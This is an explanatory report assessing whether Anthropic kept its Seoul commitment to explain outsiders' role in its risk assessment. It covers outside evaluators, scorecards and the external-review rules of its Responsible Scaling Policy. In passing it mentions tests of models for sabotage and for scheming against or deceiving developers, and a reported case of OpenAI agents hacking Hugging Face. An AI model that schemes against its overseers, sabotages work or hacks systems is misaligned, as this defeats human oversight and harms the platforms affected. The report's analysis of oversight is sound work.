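# Did Anthropic keep its Seoul promise to explain who outside the company helps assess its risks?

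## What the commitment asks for and how to test it

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. These are voluntary promises about severe risks from advanced AI. The last of the eight, Commitment VIII, requires each company to explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its risks.

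Anthropic has broadly explained who outside the company helps assess its risks, but only partly explained what they do. On its Transparency Hub, the part of its website about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic names two government institutes and a nonprofit among the outside evaluators of its models, and it links that passage to the Seoul commitments. It adds that independent outside parties may review its Risk Reports, the assessments of its models' dangers that it publishes every three to six months. The Hub has much less detail about when the outsiders come in, what they get to see, or what happens if they find something wrong.

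The question is only whether Anthropic explained the role outsiders play in assessing its risks, not how large that role is. A company could explain a tiny role perfectly or a large one badly. Neither the size of the role nor the quality of the explanation is enough to show whether the models are safe.

### The Seoul text

Britain and South Korea hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after the first such meeting, at Bletchley Park in England. The companies' commitments came out on the opening day. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) has nine American companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, xAI, Inflection AI and Anthropic itself), along with Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, Zhipu.ai of China, and two from the United Arab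 Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported. (Governments issued papers of their own at Seoul, such as the one in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Those are statements by states and separate from the companies' text.)

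The main deliverable was a safety framework, a published policy on how a company identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. The signatories had to publish one by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, so the deadline was easy for it to meet, but it was harder for others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, when there were twenty signatories.

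The commitments are voluntary, and the text provides for no regulator or penalty. Much of the checking has fallen to watchdogs such as the Midas Project, a nonprofit that grades the signatories. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the commitments on the day they were announced but said that regulation would have to accompany them. There was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of four developers had not yet given Britain's new testing institute the pre-release access to their models that they had agreed to at Bletchley.

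British MPs were still raising concerns about AI oversight in autumn 2026. In the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments remained sufficient after OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed statutory powers for access to models and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation.

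Still, a voluntary promise is a promise. Anthropic made this one in public, and the wording is precise enough to check.

### Commitment VIII, phrase by phrase

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is a September 2024 archive copy of the full text. The change log on the UK government's official page of the same title (2024) shows one later update, which added companies to the list.

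Commitment VIII opens with the words "Explain how, if at all". The duty to explain falls on the company. An outside laboratory's published account of testing Claude is good evidence that the laboratory took part, but Anthropic has explained nothing until it gives its own account or at least points readers to the laboratory's.

The paragraph doesn't say what form the explanation must take or where it must appear, so a company may spread it over several documents. It also doesn't say the explanation must be "public", a word the previous paragraph does use. One could argue that a private letter to a ministry would be enough. That reading seems strained, because Commitment VIII comes under a heading about transparency to external actors and lists the public as one of them.

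The words "if at all" mean that companies don't have to give outsiders any role. A company that gives them none can comply by saying so plainly, but it can't stay silent, because readers who find nothing about outside checks can't tell whether there were none or the company left them out.

The commitment gives "governments, civil society, academics, and the public" as examples of external actors. A commercial testing firm would therefore count too, and a company need not involve every group listed.

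Then come the things that outsiders might assess, and there are three of them:

- **The risks of the company's models and systems.** Could this model help someone make a pathogen, or break into a power station's network?
- **The adequacy of its safety framework.** Are the danger thresholds in the right place, and would the planned safeguards be strong enough?
- **Its adherence to that framework.** Did the company do what its own policy required?

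An outsider can assess one of the three without assessing the others. Virologists who test a model for weapons knowledge may never look at the policy. A critic with only the published policy can judge whether it is adequate, but not whether the company follows it, because that takes internal records or people willing to talk. Short summaries tend to lose this distinction. Computer Weekly's summary of Commitment VIII, for instance, mentioned outsiders' part in the risk assessment process but left out the framework and the company's adherence to it. Under that version, a company could satisfy the commitment by listing its model testers, though the list would cover only one of the three objects in the actual wording.

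### What the other paragraphs cover

Outsiders turn up elsewhere in the commitments, and it is easy to credit a company under the wrong paragraph.

Under paragraph I, companies assessing risks should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", including those by independent evaluators and by their home governments. A company that carefully studied every outside test result but never mentioned the testers in public would do well under paragraph I but fail Commitment VIII. Similarly, under paragraph II, companies should define thresholds with input from "trusted actors".

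Under paragraph VII, the general transparency clause, companies should be open about how they carry out paragraphs I to VI, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Even then, they should share the more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home government (for Anthropic, the US government).

Commitment VIII has no such exceptions. Read literally, the exceptions in paragraph VII do not apply to it, since they qualify only openness about paragraphs I to VI. Companies can still mostly comply without publishing secrets. For example, a company can explain a government laboratory's role by writing that the laboratory tested a model for cyberattack skills and that the results are confidential. This does not reveal how to carry out an attack.

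In the preamble, the signatories also said they expected their approaches to all eight paragraphs to change, and they promised to be transparent about changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". So if Anthropic changes the outsiders' role, it has committed to publicly explaining both the new arrangement and the reasons for it. This matters in practice because Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026.

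### UK AISI, CAISI and METR

The evaluators Anthropic names on its Hub are the ones that come up most often in its case, and two of them have changed their names since the Seoul commitment.

UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025 in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the same announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would continue to work closely with it. The institute depends on such voluntary cooperation because it has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They recount that in September 2026 the White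 House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access after 17 days.

CAISI is the American counterpart, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. According to NIST, it began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By late October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as recent. Anthropic's Hub still uses the name CAISI, as do most documents from the period. The centre's mission, as stated in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation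 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, such as those useful for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models and reviews companies' risk assessments. Because it is a private body, it sees only the unpublished work that a company agrees to show it. Its founder, Beth Barnes, was among those who praised the Seoul commitments when they came out.

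### Two readings and a test

How much does a company have to say before it has explained "how"? There are two reasonable answers.

On the lenient reading, a company only has to name who takes part. The best argument for this reading is that paragraph II requires companies to explain how they decided on their thresholds and to give "specific examples" of intolerable situations. The drafters could ask for detail when they wanted it, and they did not ask for it in Commitment VIII. A general reference to outside experts would still fall short. On the day of signing, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, said that the company worked with "external experts to make sure our models are safe". He was giving a quote for a press release, not trying to meet the commitment, but if Anthropic had published nothing else on the matter, it would have failed even the lenient test, because the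 quote identifies nobody.

The strict reading requires four more things: at what stage the outsiders enter, what access they get, what they may publish, and what effect their findings have. The case for this reading rests on the word "how" and the phrase "the process of assessing". A list of names shows only who is involved. A tester with a week of ordinary chat access looks the same on a list as one with two months and the safeguards switched off. A list also doesn't show timing. UK AISI could have stayed on every company's list of evaluators throughout the 17 days in autumn 2026, while a model released in that time might have reached the public before it reached the institute.

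The strict reading fits the wording better. But the four questions are only one way of specifying "how", and a company could fairly object to being marked down on a question that nobody asked it in 2024. The lenient reading is the minimum, and a company has no good defence for failing to meet it.

The table applies each of the two readings to each of the three objects. The commitments include no scoring method, so this is an unofficial one made for judging Anthropic's case.

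| What outsiders might assess | Lenient reading: the company must | Strict reading: the company must also tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of models and systems | Name those who test or review its models, or state that nobody does | Whether they test before or after release; which version and tools they get; what they may publish; whether their findings can change or delay a release |
| Adequacy of the safety framework | Name those who review the policy, or state that nobody does | Whether they see it in draft; what internal evidence they get; whether their comments may appear in public; what the company changed in response |
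| Adherence to the framework | Name those who check its conduct against the policy, or state that nobody does | How often they check; which records and staff they can reach; whether they may publish a verdict; what follows from a bad one |

An invented company, Corvane, announces that the Lindqvist Laboratory tests each of its models for biological risks before release. It also names two law professors who have commented on its safety framework. It publishes nothing else on the subject.

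For model risks, Corvane passes on the lenient reading. On the strict reading, it has answered one of the four questions, because readers know that the laboratory is involved before release. They don't know what access the laboratory has, whether it may publish, or whether Corvane has ever acted on a finding. For the framework's adequacy, Corvane passes on the lenient reading by naming the professors, but it has answered none of the four strict questions. Readers can't tell whether the professors saw an early draft and had half of it rewritten, or got the finished document the evening before publication.

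Corvane fails on adherence under both readings because it has said nothing about it. It could fix this by stating, "Nobody outside Corvane checks whether we follow our framework." That sentence would pass even the strict test, because with no outsiders involved there is no stage, access or effect to describe. The words "if at all" allow this, even though Corvane's conduct would be no better than before.

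Corvane would need to write a little more to get a full strict pass for model risks. It might add that the laboratory gets the finished model for three weeks with its safety filters off, that the laboratory may publish anything except dangerous technical detail, and that the executives who decide on release must answer the laboratory's report in writing but may overrule it. That would answer all four questions, even if the executives overruled the laboratory every time.

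## How outside scorecards graded Anthropic

Four outside scorecards are relevant to Anthropic's dealings with outsiders, but none grades Commitment VIII separately. The closest is the *Anthropic Transparency Report* from CRFM, a research centre at Stanford University, which scores two related disclosures. Anthropic earned a point for disclosing who it contracts to evaluate its models' risks. It missed another because it had not disclosed the terms on which outsiders test the models before release. The other three scorecards all rank Anthropic first, but on the overall quality of its policies or safety work.

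### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker (2025) is the only one of the four scorecards that deals specifically with the Seoul promises. It grades the sixteen original signatories. Tyler Johnston, the group's executive director, launched it on 10 February 2025, the first official day of the Paris summit and the day the safety frameworks were due. The group announced the results in a press release nine days later. Anthropic got a B-, the highest grade, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to publicly fulfil every component of the commitment.

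ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks down the tracker's results further: six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. A third-party mirror of the tracker lists Anthropic as "Fulfilled", which would put it in the first group.

That verdict probably covers only Anthropic's "red line" risk evaluation policies, which set limits on how dangerous a model may become, rather than all its Seoul promises, Commitment VIII included. The press release describes the promise as one to implement such policies, and according to the mirror, the verdicts rest on five "red line" components. The published findings fit that description. The Midas Project criticised every company's risk thresholds as vague and incomplete, and credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with addressing particular dangers, such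 as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers. None of these findings concerns the people outside a company who help assess its risks.

There is no known tracker grade for Commitment VIII. The B- can't substitute for one, because Anthropic could have earned it with an excellent account of its outside testers or with no account at all.

Anthropic's B- was the best grade Johnston gave, but he told readers not to take the grades too seriously. Posting on the forum LessWrong as tylerjohnston, he called the tracker "one opinionated take" on the quality of the commitments as written and, where he had evidence, as carried out. He also wrote that both compliance and quality were much worse than he had hoped, and that the policies differed mostly in how vague they were.

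The grade also covers only the Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which Anthropic revised in May 2025 and rewrote in 2026 as version 3.0. It predates the Risk Reports that version 3.0 introduced and the outside reviews of 2025 and 2026. Johnston planned to update the tracker as companies changed their policies, and he was still examining Anthropic's thresholds on LessWrong after the May 2025 revision, but there appears to be no record of a later grade for Anthropic. The B- does show that Anthropic had a framework in place at the deadline, and that a critical reader thought it the best of the sixteen.

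### Names without terms

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI developers disclose. Each indicator is a question scored 1 or 0. Three indicators in the December 2025 edition concern outsiders and risk. The graders worked mainly from Anthropic's Transparency Hub and its Claude 4 system card, which describes the models' abilities, tests and risks.

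The first of the three is whether the developer discloses the parties it contracts to evaluate risks. Anthropic scored 1. The evidence included Apollo Research, which tested for sabotage; the consultancy Deloitte; the US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency; METR; and the British and American government institutes. Several of these are partners rather than contractors, but the graders evidently counted them.

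Anthropic scored 0 on outside testing before release. To earn this point, a developer must name the testers and disclose both the terms of their work, such as who controls publication of the results, and any payment. Anthropic had named its testers, but the graders found no terms of engagement. The index includes a sample answer, only a few sentences long, that would have been enough. In it, a developer gives METR access before release. METR decides whether to publish its results and what to include in them, but must show them to the developer first. METR receives no payment.

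These two marks come close to the lenient and strict readings of Commitment VIII, at least for model risks. Anthropic passes for naming its outside assessors but fails for not explaining the terms of their work. The match is inexact partly because Commitment VIII doesn't mention payment, though payment is useful to know about. The zero also gives no credit for things Anthropic did explain. The system card reported that the two government institutes tested Claude Opus 4 before its release, and it described the version Apollo Research received as an early snapshot. These details answer part of the strict reading's questions about timing and access. A 0 would therefore be too harsh as a mark for Commitment VIII as a whole, but it is fair on the narrower question of what outsiders may publish.

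The last of the three indicators measures whether outsiders could rerun the company's risk evaluations using published code and prompts. Anthropic scored 0 here too, because it had released the materials for only some of its tests. Anthropic said it withheld the rest because some contain dangerous information and because published tests can end up in a model's training data, which would spoil them as tests. Both reasons are sensible, and explaining why outsiders can't rerun the tests is enough for Commitment VIII.

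The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent but less precise. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. One indicator covers independent review of a company's safety evaluations, and another whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to a model before release. The institute also surveyed the companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to their outside evaluators, and five responded, including Anthropic.

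But the experts graded whole domains, not indicators, and each could weight the indicators as they chose. Anthropic's C+ for risk assessment therefore reflects both outside testing and the company's own. In the written remarks, the Future of Life Institute attributed OpenAI's lead in this domain partly to that company's "diverse engagement with external testing", while it praised Anthropic for evaluating whether models can do AI research on their own or scheme against their developers. This suggests that the panel found OpenAI's outside testing more impressive, but it doesn't show which company explained its outside testing better.

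### Outside checks on the framework

The fullest evidence on the framework's adequacy and Anthropic's adherence to it comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%.

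Several of the criteria concern outsiders. Anthropic's scores on them range widely:

| Criterion | Anthropic | Highest score | Reason for Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| External audit | 75% | 90% (G42) | Promises roughly annual third-party reviews, but of procedure only |
| Outside replication of capability tests | 50% | 50% (Anthropic) | Provides for outside involvement, but at its own discretion |
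| Outside replication of safeguard stress tests | 50% | 50% (Anthropic) | Promises to share evaluation materials publicly |
| Outside vetting of how it monitors safeguards | 25% | 50% (OpenAI) | Expects security audits to include independent validation; seeks expert input |
| Outside verification of security measures | 25% | 25% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Plans independent audits but does not make them mandatory |
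| Outside verification of safeguards against misuse | 10% | 25% (OpenAI and G42) | Promises only to seek outside input |
| No interference with outsiders' findings | 0% | 0% | Makes no such promise, and nor does any other company |

The audit score is the most relevant to Anthropic's adherence to its framework. Only G42 scored higher, and Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. But a review of procedure can establish only that Anthropic took the steps it had promised, not whether those steps reduced any risk. This limit is not a failing under Commitment VIII, and Anthropic gets some credit for stating it, because readers then know what the reviewer will and won't check.

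There was much less on outsiders' role in judging whether the framework is adequate. One of the study's criteria is whether companies seek outside guidance on how much risk to accept, and almost every company scored 0% on it.

All twelve companies scored 0% on the table's last criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Stanford CRFM found a similar gap in Anthropic's disclosures, which showed who had tested Claude but not whether the testers were free to publish unfavorable findings.

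Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so Anthropic got no credit for anything it explained on its Transparency Hub or in a system card. They scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, so their scores don't cover version 3.0.

The Future of Life Institute collected its evidence after version 3.0 came out. Its panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, again the highest grade, and the institute listed "commitments for third-party audits" among the framework's strengths. It also complained that the newer frameworks of five companies, including Anthropic, sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits", but didn't say which of the five it meant. Outside audits were apparently not the panel's main worry about Anthropic. The institute urged Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit and Meta to set up auditing mechanisms, but its four recommendations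 to Anthropic concerned pausing development, measurable thresholds, prevention and military use.

These two scorecards share some of their material, so their agreement is not fully independent confirmation. For its section on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, though its own panel did the grading. Stanford CRFM used a different method and different documents, so its agreement counts for more. Broadly, all three found that Anthropic either names outside assessors or promises to use them, but they had doubts about the conditions. Stanford found that the terms were undisclosed, and SaferAI found no guarantee against interference. The doubt in the 2026 index was about assessors' independence across the industry.

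### A good grade and a kept promise

Even a precise grade for the quality of Anthropic's framework wouldn't settle whether the company kept Commitment VIII. A company could fulfill every component that The Midas Project's tracker checked and still have a mediocre policy. Six companies had fulfilled them all, but none of the sixteen got more than a B-.

A policy can also score poorly even though it explains outsiders' role accurately. Stelling and colleagues gave lower scores to phrases such as "we may consider" than to firm promises, which suited their purpose of measuring what a company had bound itself to do. But if a company consults outsiders only when it chooses to, "we may consult outsiders" is an accurate explanation of their role, and Commitment VIII requires nothing firmer. Conversely, a company that promised a yearly audit without ever naming the auditor could score well for its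 stronger policy while giving a weaker explanation of who assesses its risks.

An invented company, Corvane, could meet Commitment VIII on adherence by admitting that no outsider checks its conduct, but that admission would score at or near 0% for external audit. Of the scorecards here, only Stanford's index clearly treats disclosure the way the commitment does. A developer can earn its point on pre-release testing by disclosing that no outsider did any.

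The 2026 index has an indicator named after the Seoul commitments, but it is no more helpful than the tracker. The Future of Life Institute defines it as adherence to pledges to develop safety frameworks, which doesn't cover the paragraph on outsiders. The indicator is also one of ten in the information-sharing domain, which include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and how it engages with AI legislation. Anthropic got a B+ for the whole domain, so readers can't tell how it did on the Seoul indicator, let alone on Commitment VIII.

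The two Stanford marks are therefore the most useful outside evidence. They come from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and cover only model testing. They don't show whether Anthropic has explained who judges its framework or who checks that the company follows it.

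## What Anthropic's standing documents say about outsiders

Anthropic explains the outsiders' role mainly in its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Transparency Hub. In the policy, it describes in some detail how outsiders would review its Risk Reports, but it names no reviewer. On the Hub, it names three testers but explains little about how they work. The explanation is weakest on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. Anthropic has promised a roughly yearly outside check on this since at least March 2025, but there appears to be no published result.

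### The policy at the February 2025 deadline

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was in force when the safety frameworks came due in Paris. Seven weeks later, Anthropic replaced it with version 2.1 (2025). The changelog for 2.1 lists no change to the part about outsiders, so the later text is a fair guide to the earlier one. In version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that the policy "helps satisfy" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it made in Seoul.

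Under Section 7.2 of the policy, "Transparency and External Input", Anthropic "will" seek input from outside experts while it develops and runs its assessments of what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. It "may" also ask them before it makes a final decision. According to other parts of the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make that decision. They generally use outside feedback to improve later assessments, though on high-stakes issues they would "likely" ask for it before deciding. If they decide to go ahead, they pass any outside feedback to the board before the model's release.

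So readers in early 2025 could learn roughly when outside experts got involved and that their role was advisory, with two executives making the decisions, but not who the experts were or what they got to see.

Anthropic also promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than its standard level at the time. This would inform the government but not involve it in the assessment. A footnote adds that if Anthropic chose not to release a model publicly but kept training it or used it in a limited way, it would probably share details of its evaluations with the government.

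Anthropic disclosed less about who judges the policy itself. It thanked "many external groups" for their guidance on the policy but named only METR, which it credited with the general idea of a responsible scaling policy. It gave an email address for suggestions. It also promised to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust on changes to the policy and described the Trust as an external body. That description is a stretch, because although the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, they elect members of its board and so are part of how the company governs itself. If they counted as outsiders in the Seoul sense, a company could meet Commitment VIII by describing its own governance structure.

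### A yearly review with no published result

Under the last item in section 7.2, Anthropic would commission a third party about once a year to review whether it had kept to the policy's main procedural commitments, but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic said nobody had done such a review for a policy of this kind before, so it expected to adjust the list of commitments under review.

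Anthropic keeps a public page of updates to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). As of 26 May 2026, nearly fourteen months after version 2.1 took effect, the page mentioned no third-party review. The closest item was a candid self-review from October 2024 of where the company had fallen short in the policy's first year. For instance, one round of evaluations was three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

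Anthropic promised to commission a third-party review of its procedures but never promised to publish it, and the July 2026 version of its policy still contains the promise almost word for word. The review may have taken place in private, but readers aren't told who the reviewer is or whether the review has happened. On adherence, Anthropic's policy therefore fails even the lenient reading of Commitment VIII. A sentence naming the reviewer and the date would have been a large improvement, without revealing anything confidential.

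### How external review works

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 as version 3.0. The main new role for outsiders is external review, in which a body outside the company receives a fuller Risk Report than the public does and publishes comments on it. Section 3.6 sets out the procedure, and Anthropic has amended it since, most recently in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

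**The trigger.** A review is mandatory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version is "significantly redacted". Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if either of two things is true:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

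A report is significantly redacted if the cuts keep an outside reader from meaningfully judging whether its conclusions are right. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide whether a report meets that definition.

The redaction condition makes sense on its own, since anyone can review a report that hides nothing important. The capability condition is harder to defend, because Anthropic could redact most of the evidence about a model just below the threshold and the policy wouldn't automatically require any outsider to see it.

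Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, call the capability condition "a very high bar". They object that independent review happens only under narrow conditions, which leaves Anthropic largely assessing itself. (They still ended up more positive about the rewrite than they had been at first, partly because of the Risk Reports.)

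Anthropic responds that mandatory external review is a minimum. It says it aims to work towards comprehensive public review as a normal practice, but it calls the effort an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its current models "do not yet require external review" and that it was already running pilots. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was excited about the move towards external review. Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic could help establish such organisations by committing to work with them.

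They have the better argument about how strong the policy is. But a high bar doesn't breach Commitment VIII as long as Anthropic explains it, and Anthropic did. Anyone who read the policy and the announcement in February 2026 could tell that outside review was then voluntary and what would make it compulsory.

In April 2026 Anthropic also allowed the Trust to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, even if neither condition is met. The review may be private, in which case the public might never hear of it.

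Reviewers need experience with testing AI for dangerous abilities and with the ways such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so a firm that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income and reputation would be a poor choice. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but since April the Trust has had to approve them.

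Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic may cut material from their copy only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, not simply because the material is sensitive. Several reviewers may split the report, as long as at least one of them sees each section.

Outside reviewers receive a report. Anthropic expects to spend "some time" answering their questions, but section 3.6 gives them no right to test a model, search internal records or interview staff. They can therefore find flaws in the report's reasoning more easily than factual errors.

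Anthropic asks reviewers for a public written report on whether the Risk Report contains enough information, how strong its analysis is, where they disagree with it and how to reduce the risks further. They also have to judge the redactions, including whether anything hidden from the public matters to their disagreements. They may not disclose confidential information, but they may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

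SaferAI found that the 2025 policy had no promise against interfering with outsiders' findings. The new promise largely fills that gap, but in the policy Anthropic makes it only to reviewers of Risk Reports, not to the people who test its models.

The reviewers' findings have little formal force. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board, and a mandatory review starts only after they have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to answer a critical review or change course because of one. A review also might not come before a model's release, because Risk Reports follow their own schedule.

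Anthropic will also "usually" ask "trusted external parties" for feedback on a draft, and the two executives see any feedback received before they approve the report. Because these advisers comment earlier than the formal reviewers, they have a better chance of changing the report, but the policy doesn't identify them or require their comments to be public.

### What changed and what Anthropic explained

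The signatories promised at Seoul to give public reasons when they changed their approach. Anthropic's record on this is uneven:

| Version | Change affecting outsiders | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Introduces external review of Risk Reports | To make its decisions more transparent and accountable |
| 3.0 | Drops the promise to notify the US government | None |
| 3.0 | Replaces the firm promise to consult experts during assessments with feedback it will "usually" seek | None |
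| 3.2 (April 2026) | Lets the Trust request reviews and approve reviewers | None |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Rules out "highly capable" status if AI's help only keeps progress steady or slows its decline | The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement |
| 3.4 | Lets several reviewers divide a report | None; it called this a clarification |
| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose each redaction | None, though it noted that its previous report already did so |
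| 3.4 | Guarantees the unredacted report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows |

The last change guarantees access to the full report to fewer people inside Anthropic, and the company explained why. This matters for outsiders too, because Anthropic relies partly on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and an objection could help trigger an external review.

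The clearest lapse is that Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government without saying so. The changelog entry for version 3.0 only links to the announcement, which doesn't mention the change. The reason may be innocent. Anthropic had tied the notice to its old system of safety levels, which it stopped using to set future requirements, so the clause needed rewriting anyway, but a sentence explaining this would have been enough.

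External review also doesn't directly cover the adequacy of the policy, because reviewers comment on Risk Reports. Readers have changed the policy's wording in one recorded case. In April 2026, Anthropic said it had rewritten two passages in version 3.0 that readers had found unclear, one about the automated-research threshold and one about its freedom to pause development. It didn't say who the readers were. This is limited evidence that outsiders affect the policy, and it doesn't explain who reviews it.

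### The Transparency Hub

The Hub is where Anthropic most directly addresses its Seoul promise, and it is a better starting point than the policy for finding out who tests Claude. Anthropic updated it on 23 July 2026. Five of its passages are tagged for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, but the tags don't include paragraph numbers, so readers have to work out which passages address Commitment VIII.

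The passage that comes closest to keeping the promise is a list of nine ways of assessing risk that Anthropic says it "may employ". Taken literally, that wording doesn't commit Anthropic to using any of them. But in the item on outside evaluations, Anthropic states as fact that it has worked with UK AISI, CAISI and METR. If the promise is read leniently, that is enough to keep it for model risks.

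The same list includes an independent certification of Anthropic's AI management system under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic says such certifications validate its "risk frameworks". The certification is some evidence of an outside check on how the company manages AI, but Anthropic doesn't name the certifier there or connect the certification to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

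Archived copies show that the central passage has changed little. One, dated 19 November 2024, mentions a research project that Anthropic launched in February 2025, so its wording was probably online around the Paris deadline. In that copy Anthropic wrote that "we work with" the two government institutes and METR. By August 2025 Anthropic had changed this to "have worked with", and the July 2026 wording is the same. The change of tense may mean little, because in all three versions Anthropic also describes its collaboration with the government institutes in the present tense. More notably, Anthropic added nothing to the passage about when the three bodies test a model, what they get or what happens to their findings.

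According to the Hub's cybersecurity section, outside evaluators access the models through an API, the interface software uses to send requests to Claude, and where possible Anthropic uses a setting that prevents storage of the content. This partly answers the strict reading of the Seoul promise, but Anthropic tagged it to a different set of commitments, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

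By contrast, in July 2026 Anthropic described its Risk Reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". This wording could give too strong an impression, because someone who hadn't read section 3.6 might reasonably conclude that outsiders review every report.

Anthropic names METR, a civil society organisation, as helping to assess severe risks. However, most of what Anthropic writes about civil society and academics concerns harms other than the catastrophic risks at issue in the Seoul text. It mentions collaborating with civil society on child safety and elections. It also names three partners, including research centres at American University and Middlebury, that helped check how its models perform on violent extremism. A passage tagged to Seoul mentions academics as partners in the science of AI safety but doesn't name them.

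Anthropic's clearest account of how outsiders influenced its work is also about child safety. Experts at Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, told the company about signs of grooming. Anthropic used their advice to update its detection systems, its rules for users and its models, and to design later tests. It explained in a few lines who advised it and what it did as a result, but it hasn't done the same on the Hub for UK AISI, CAISI or METR.

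Anthropic may understate how it involves the public. It pays outsiders who find ways around the filters on its models, and it lists these rewards in its policy among its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Members of the public therefore help test a safeguard against a severe risk, but the passage about the rewards on the Hub has no Seoul tag.

### The Frontier Compliance Framework and SB 53

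In December 2025 Anthropic published a second safety document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with California's SB 53 and other regulations. It covers some dangers, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, that have no threshold of their own in the Responsible Scaling Policy. On the Hub, Anthropic summarises the framework without mentioning outside evaluators.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. Williams and Freund say it builds partly on voluntary frameworks like Anthropic's. Under the act, large developers of advanced AI must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well their safeguards work. The act doesn't require them to use third-party evaluators, but when they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary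 of the extent to which such evaluators were involved.

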